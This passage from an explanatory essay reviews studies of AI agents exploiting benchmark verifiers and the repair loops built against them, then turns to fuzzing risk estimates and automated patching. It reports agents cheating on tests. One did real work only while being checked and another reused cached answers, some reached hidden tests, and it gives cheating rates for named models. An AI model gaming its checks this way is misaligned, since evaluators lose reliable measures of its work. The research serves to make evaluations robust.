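Separation provided most of the protection against attackers without the code. When the researchers left it out, 82% of attacks using reported exploits still worked after the full loop. Separation barely helped against an attacker with the code, and most attacks still worked even after 15 rounds of repair. The pattern was stronger on KernelBench, where none of Claude's attacks worked after repair when it didn't have the code, but 81% worked when it did.

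Repairing the verifier over several rounds also mattered. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated verifier and repaired it once, with the same checks. After this single repair, 83% of the attacks with the code still worked, compared with 63% after the loop. The single repair cost about $0.24 per task and the loop cost $1.45, so some of the loop's advantage may reflect its larger budget. But new attacks on a repaired verifier can reveal weaknesses that didn't matter before. On one KernelBench task, the attacker did the real work only while the verifier was checking its answers, so the fixer made the verifier check every timed run too. The attacker then computed the answer once and reused it, because the inputs repeated. The next repair supplied new inputs each time.

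The checks on each repair protected honest agents. Without them, the honest pass rate ended at 71% instead of 91%, with nearly all the loss in the first two rounds. The evidence for the fresh solver alone is mixed. It caught a faulty repair that 11 replayed solutions had missed and that would have withheld a file a new honest solution needed. But removing the solver while keeping the other two checks did not lower the average honest pass rate.

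In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI examined 3,810 passes from existing evaluation runs instead of staging attacks. They repaired three tasks in which an agent appeared to have reached protected material, such as a reference solution.

One of these repairs shows why replaying an old attack isn't enough to check a fix. An early version blocked the route the agent had used, so the recorded attack failed. But a copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts found it. After the researchers removed the copy, a new set of attempts included one honest pass, and none accessed the hidden test. In another of the three tasks, blocking the outside network left the problem hard but still solvable, with one honest pass in nine attempts.

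The same study also shows how quickly a test of a verifier can go out of date. On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and was zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues warn that the runs differed in their settings, including access to the network and to old versions of the code, so the fall may not be due to the models alone. They measured what agents did during ordinary tests, whereas Zeng and colleagues measured what agents could do when told to cheat. The second kind of measurement is more relevant to a modeller whose planner searches for the highest score.

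### When is it safe to stop looking?

Stopping repairs after several failed attacks can leave a verifier highly exploitable. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the attacker couldn't read the verifier's code and the fixers didn't share repairs. After two rounds, the attacker could find no more exploits, so the loop classified the verifier as robust. Yet 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks using reported exploits still worked, and Claude Opus 4.7's attacks succeeded exactly as often as before any repair.

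Software testers have long faced a version of this problem. They often use a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs and checks whether any of them crash it. Even if a week of fuzzing finds no bugs, some *residual risk* remains, which *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines as the probability that the next input reveals a bug.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this risk with methods from ecology. An ecologist catches animals in a forest, sorts them into species and estimates how many species the sample missed. Böhme treats each input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour, such as the path an input takes through the code, as a species. Nearly all the information about the missing species comes from the rare ones.

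The *Good-Turing estimate* puts this into a formula. The chance that the next observation is of a new type is approximately

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose 1,000 runs of a planner find 12 types of exploit exactly once each, and other types more than once. The chance that the next run finds a new type is then about 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so finding one should take about 83 more runs on average. This is because any one of the 1,000 runs, had it come last, would have found a new type only if no other run had found the same type, which is true of 12 runs.

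A related formula estimates how many types are still missing. If 6 types appeared exactly twice, about 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 types are missing. Together they account for the 1.2%, so each would turn up about once in 1,000 runs.

Böhme's example is a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. Because no input had caused a crash, any crash would have to come from a new path, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the program.

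This count is far more informative to a modeller than the time since the last exploit, but it applies only to the planner that did the searching. On one KernelBench task, 49 attacks without access to the code missed an exploit that attackers with access found twice. The count must also restart after each repair, because the earlier runs sampled the unrepaired model. It measures how often a planner finds new exploits, but not how much damage they do.

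A planner that learns from its earlier runs causes a more serious problem, because the formula assumes that every run draws from the same distribution. Suppose an exploit takes two steps, each of which a random run gets right once in 1,000 tries. A planner that starts afresh every time needs about a million runs to find both together, while one that keeps the first step and builds on it needs about 2,000. Until it finds the first step, the counts don't show that the exploit is about to become a thousand times more likely.

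Böhme's early experiments suggested that the estimates work well even for a fuzzer that learns in this way. But later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimates substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusts those estimates may need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The paper proposes new estimators that account for the changing odds.

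A modeller could avoid the problem by restarting the planner from scratch many times and counting each complete search as one observation. That restores the assumption, but each observation then takes a great deal of computation. Training a single adversary for the Go program KataGo took hundreds of days of computation, so training 1,000 of them is impractical.

### The price of the next bug

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) measured how much more computing power it takes to find additional bugs, using more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the same time might take twice as many machines, and each bug after that might take another doubling.

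Their explanation is that bugs differ greatly in how easily a random input triggers them. If an input has probability pᵢ of triggering bug i, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the bugs. Suppose a program has bugs with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. The first takes about 10 inputs to find, the second about 100, and each further bug takes ten times as many as the one before. Ten times as many machines would find all the known bugs ten times faster, but would typically find only one new bug in the original time.

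Böhme and Falk used the timings of ordinary runs, rather than thousands of machines, to calculate what faster testing would have found. They assumed that extra machines work together perfectly, so finding the same bugs in practice would take more machines. The fuzzers they studied can't reason about the program they test, so a language model that reads the code may avoid the pattern for a while.

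Zeng and colleagues' results on Terminal Bench show falling returns. The first two rounds after separation cut the success rate of attacks made with access to the code by 19 percentage points, and the next thirteen cut it by another 14. This isn't a clean test of the same law, because every repair changes what the next attacker faces and may introduce a new weakness. Still, the results suggest that a modeller whose loop has stopped finding errors should change how the planner searches before running more of the same search.

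### Patches that pass their tests and break something else

Programmers tried to automate repairs long before language models could do it. The older repair tools make many small random changes to a faulty program and keep a version that passes all its tests. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested two of these tools on 998 faulty programs that students had written for a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one that the tools used to find a patch and one that the researchers used to judge it.

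Every patch passed all the tests in the first set by definition, but the median patch passed only 75% of those in the second. Both tools were more likely to worsen than improve programs that already passed most of their tests, because those programs had more working behaviour to break. Repairing an agent model that already matches its data fairly well carries the same risk.

More thorough tests led to better patches. Tests an instructor wrote from the assignment's requirements also worked much better than tests a computer generated from a correct program. The tools overfitted to the tests, but no worse than the students, who could see only how many tests their programs passed. The programs were tiny, with reference solutions of 13 to 24 lines, and today's language models write far better patches. But a tool that checks its patches against only one set of tests still can't detect errors those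 tests miss.

### What automation can do for a modeller of people

Much of this process would carry over to agent models. A language model could read the behavioural rules and propose policies likely to exploit them. Another could write several candidate repairs overnight, and a program could check each one against every record of how people have behaved. Teams whose models share components, such as a rule for how households save, could share their repairs. Zeng and colleagues' loop cost between $1.45 and $4.42 per task, not counting some of the checking. The seven rounds of the *HCMD-zero* investment game cost about $40,000.

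The solver doesn't carry over to simulated agent models. When a fixer changes a verifier, a language model can produce a new honest solution in minutes, and its honesty can be checked against the written task. The equivalent after a change to a simulated person would be to observe what real people do under a policy that nobody has tried.

Old records can't do this job, for the same reason the reference solution couldn't on KernelBench. Suppose an automated fixer responds to the 100% tax by adding a rule that nobody works at any tax rate above 40%. The repaired model matches all the government's records, which stop at 40%. The planner now chooses 40% and correctly predicts revenue of 0.320, so the attacks fail and the model passes every check. But the model predicts that a 50% tax would raise nothing, when it would raise 0.333. No planner will exploit this error, and the government loses its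 best policy, the 50% tax.

A language model playing the taxpayer could catch a crude repair, such as one in which everyone stops working at a 41% tax. It would be much less useful for choosing between two plausible repairs, such as one in which people work 0.67 of full time at a 50% tax and one in which they work 0.60, because the simulated taxpayer is another agent model that also needs checking against real people. Automation can narrow the choice to a few such candidates and find the tax rate at which their predictions differ most, but someone still has to test that rate on real people.
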